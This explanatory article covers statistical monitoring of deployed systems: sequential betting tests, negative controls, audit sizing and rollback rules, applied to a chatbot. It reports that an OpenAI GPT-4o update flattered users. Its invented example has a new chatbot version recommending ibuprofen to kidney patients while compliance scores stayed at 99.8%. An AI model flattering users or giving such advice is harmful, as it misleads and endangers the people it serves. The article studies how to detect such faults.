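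One version of the test works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. With the boldest bet that the method allows, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1.85 if the report comes from the group and shrinks by a factor of 0.85 if it doesn't. If the group files exactly 15% of the reports, the average factor is

0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1,

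so the game is fair. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. A developer that tests 20 groups and flags any that reach $200 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever flagging a group wrongly, even if it checks after every report. If the group in fact files 30% of reports, the money grows by about 7% per report and reaches $200 after about 75 reports. The real method starts with small bets and adjusts them as it learns, so it would take somewhat longer.

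The method assumes that the developer knows each group's share of users and that reports arrive independently. A coordinated reporting campaign would violate the second assumption. The guarantee covers only a group's share of reports. To conclude that the group's members suffer more harm, the analyst has to assume a limit on how much more readily they report harm than other users do.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the test on reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. An analyst would have needed to know already to look at heart inflammation to flag the groups on these dates, which is plausible given doctors' early case reports.

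The second trial used American mortgage applications from 2019. The researchers counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They knew the true rate of such refusals in 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, but nobody had filed reports, so they simulated the reports. When every rejected applicant reported and β was 1.2, the betting test raised its first flag after an average of 519 reports. The groups it flagged first suffered wrongful refusals at 1.65 times the average rate. With β at 1.8, the test needed nearly 10,000 reports.

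A faster version of the test, which used an approximation that holds only for large numbers of reports, was less reliable. In one simulation, applicants with poor finances were the most likely to report. With β at 1.6, the faster version raised its first flag after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it picked had only 1.05 times the average rate of harm. The betting test took 1,688 reports in the same simulation and picked groups with 1.71 times the average rate.

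The groups don't have to be demographic. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest using batches of a medicine, and a chatbot developer could use product versions or long conversations. But someone has to list each group beforehand. The test also misses harm that rises equally for everyone, because no group's share of the reports changes, so a developer also needs a chart that covers all groups together.

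### More harm or more reporting?

The first check after an alarm is whether exposure, the number of conversations, has changed. If 400 complaints a week come from 10 million conversations, the developer can use a rate of 40 complaints per million and a reference value of 44.8 per million. In a week with 12 million conversations, the reference value becomes 538 complaints. A count of 480 would then lower the sum by 58, but the same count in a week with 10 million conversations would raise it by 32.

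Rogerson and Yamada used the same idea for lung infections in 287 districts around Boston. They predicted each day's cases from the number of patients, the month, the long-term trend and whether it was a weekend. They set the thresholds high enough that the chance of any false alarm, across all the districts and all 303 days of monitoring, was 5%. Even so, alarms went off in 58 districts in 1999. Cases across the region had risen by about 10%, so many of these alarms may have reflected one general increase. Rogerson and Yamada warn that if the predictions are poor, alarms will reveal prediction errors more often than real health problems.

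Better record-keeping can also look like a change in harm. American researchers tested their new vaccine monitoring system on two whooping cough vaccines. The system showed fewer seizures after the older vaccine, although earlier trials had led the researchers to expect more. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes the mistake to a strong upward trend in recorded seizures, which probably came from improved data collection.

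*Negative controls* help to detect changes in how readily users complain. For a chatbot, the controls are complaint categories that the suspected fault can't affect. If complaints about medical advice, billing and slow loading all rise by 60% after a release that could only have affected the medical advice, users have probably become more willing to complain in general. One control isn't enough, though, because billing might have got worse in the same week.

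*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) studied the 2009 swine flu vaccine using 93 negative controls, which are conditions the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. If the method were unbiased, its estimated effects on these conditions would differ from zero only by chance. When vaccinated people were compared with patients from the previous year, the estimates varied widely and tended to make the vaccine look harmful. Correcting for this systematic error made more difference than correcting for repeated testing.

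Their correction subtracts the average error of the controls and adds the spread of those errors to the uncertainty. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected test statistic is

(observed effect − average control effect) ÷ √(control spread² + standard error²).

Suppose complaints about medical advice rise by 60%, which is 0.47 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.10. Without controls, the statistic is 4.7, a value that would almost never occur by chance. If 50 control categories rose by an average of 20%, or 0.18, with a spread of 0.15, the statistic falls to 1.6. A value that high would occur by chance about one time in 18, so the evidence is weak.

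Controls can work well in practice. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a sequential test on the records of about eight million insured Americans. The test detected the known dangers of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for either of the two negative controls.

Publicity about one particular harm doesn't affect billing complaints, so they can't be used to correct for it. A better control is a holdout group like Instagram's, in which randomly chosen users keep the old version. If complaints rise only among users of the new version, publicity is an unlikely explanation.

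### How many cases to audit

A random audit doesn't depend on who reports, but it has to be large. Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in the share of harmful conversations from 0.2% to 0.3%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The number of cases for each period is

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.003 × 0.997) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 31,000.

The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At ten minutes a case, this would take experts more than 5,000 hours.

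The auditors can reduce the work by sampling suspicious cases at a higher rate and giving each one less weight, as Meta's analysts do when they estimate prevalence. Using complaints to pick the suspicious cases helps little if few people complain. Suppose 5% of harmed users complain and a fifth of complaints concern real harm. The auditors would still need to review about 29,600 cases, even if they divided their effort between complaints and other conversations in the best way, because 95% of the harm occurs in conversations that nobody complained about.

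It works much better if software can also pick out risky conversations. Suppose complaints and software together flag 2% of a million conversations, and these contain 80% of the harm. The developer then needs only about 9,800 cases per period. The auditors might review 2,100 of the 20,000 flagged conversations and 7,700 of the 980,000 others. Each flagged case then stands for 9.5 conversations and each of the others for 127. If the auditors find 168 harmful cases in the first group and 3 in the second, the estimate is

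168 × 9.5 + 3 × 127 ≈ 1,980 harmful conversations, or 0.2%.

The auditors need to review unflagged conversations too, even if it is tedious to read thousands and find three problems. Harm from a new fault will appear only there if neither users nor software recognise it.

### Testing for divergence

A rise in audited harm shows that the system has become more dangerous, but to show that the metric has failed, the developer has to compare it with the audited harm. The simplest way is to apply the compliance check and the expert audit to the same random cases. In this invented example, the auditors review 31,000 conversations from each of two versions of the system.

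| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the compliance check | 30,938 (99.80%) | 30,953 (99.85%) |
| Harmful, all cases | 62 (0.20%) | 93 (0.30%) |
| Harmful, among cases that failed the check | 16 of 62 (26%) | 12 of 47 (26%) |
| Harmful, among cases that passed the check | 46 (0.15%) | 81 (0.26%) |

Compliance improved slightly while harm rose by 0.10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.08, which meets the definition of divergence. The metric fails Prentice's condition for a valid surrogate, which requires conversations that pass to be equally risky whichever version produced them. The last row shows that the risk after a pass rose by about three-quarters. An increase this large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 comparisons.

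The developer can make the same comparison between groups of users. If the chatbot passes 99.8% of checks for both kidney patients and everyone else, but auditors find far more harm among the passes for kidney patients, the metric doesn't predict harm for that group. A random audit will include few of these patients, so the auditors have to oversample them. For a clinical model, they also have to account for treatments that change the outcome.

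Divergence is harder to establish when the metric improves and harm seems to stay the same, because a small audit often misses a real change in harm. The developer should decide beforehand how much harm ought to fall if the metric is right. Suppose the rate of failed checks halves, so that harm should fall from 0.20% to 0.10%. If audits of 31,000 cases find a fall of 0.01 percentage points, give or take 0.07, they rule out the expected fall. With a margin of error of 0.15, they could not distinguish the expected fall from no fall at all.

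### From alarm to rollback

People who have just launched a product can easily find a reason to wait for more evidence. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, despite vague concerns from the company's testers. A developer can guard against such delay by writing down, before the release, which limits will trigger an alarm and how it will respond, with the limits based on the severity of the harm.

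| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One credible report of a death or life-threatening injury | Investigate the same day |
| The complaint chart raises an alarm | Within two days, check exposure, the complaint form and the controls, and read 100 random complaints |
| Users of the new version complain more than those who kept the old one | Within three more days, audit the type of conversation that the complaints describe |
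| The audit shows that dangerous answers rose by more than 5 percentage points, allowing for error | Restore the old version within 24 hours |
| The audit rules out a rise of 5 points | Keep the new version and repair the fault |
| The audit can't decide | Block the affected advice and audit more cases |

In the earlier example, the alarm went off in week 7. The chatbot had about 10 million conversations in each of the four weeks after the release, as before, and the complaint form hadn't changed. Billing and other control complaints were steady. The developer had kept a random 10% of users on the old version. Those users sent 160 complaints in four weeks, or 40 per million conversations, while the other 90% sent 1,895, or 53 per million. So the rise probably came from the new version.

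The developer's subgroup test had flagged nothing because it covered age, country and language but not illness. An employee who read 100 randomly chosen complaints about the new version noticed that about 20 came from people with kidney disease who had asked about pain relief. Such questions make up only 0.2% of conversations.

The developer then ran 400 real questions of this kind through both versions, and doctors judged the answers without knowing which version had written them. The old version recommended ibuprofen or a similar drug in 40 answers and the new one in 200, a rise of 40 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6. The compliance score was still 99.8%. The complaints had directed the doctors to these questions, whereas a general audit of 31,000 conversations would have included only about 62 of them.

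The audit result was well above the limit of 5 points, so the developer restored the old version the next day. Until then, the new version gave about 7,200 extra dangerous answers a week. Restoring an old version can bring back faults that the new one had fixed, such as poor answers about suicide. The developer should name in advance the improvements it won't give up. If a rollback would undo one of them, it should block the faulty advice instead.

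A rollback can also be limited to where the fault occurs. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) describes an example in which a scanner received a software update in week 6 and its images crossed an alarm threshold in week 7. In week 8 the staff looked for the cause and paused the AI, then corrected how it prepared the images and retested it. They put it back into use, and the readings were normal by week 10.

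Before releasing the repaired chatbot to everyone, the developer should have doctors judge its answers to a new set of kidney questions, then try it on 10% of users. The developer should also add similar questions to the compliance tests and add kidney patients to the groups covered by the subgroup test. Once the repaired version is in general use, the complaint chart can restart from zero, but the doctors should keep checking a random sample of answers to kidney patients.
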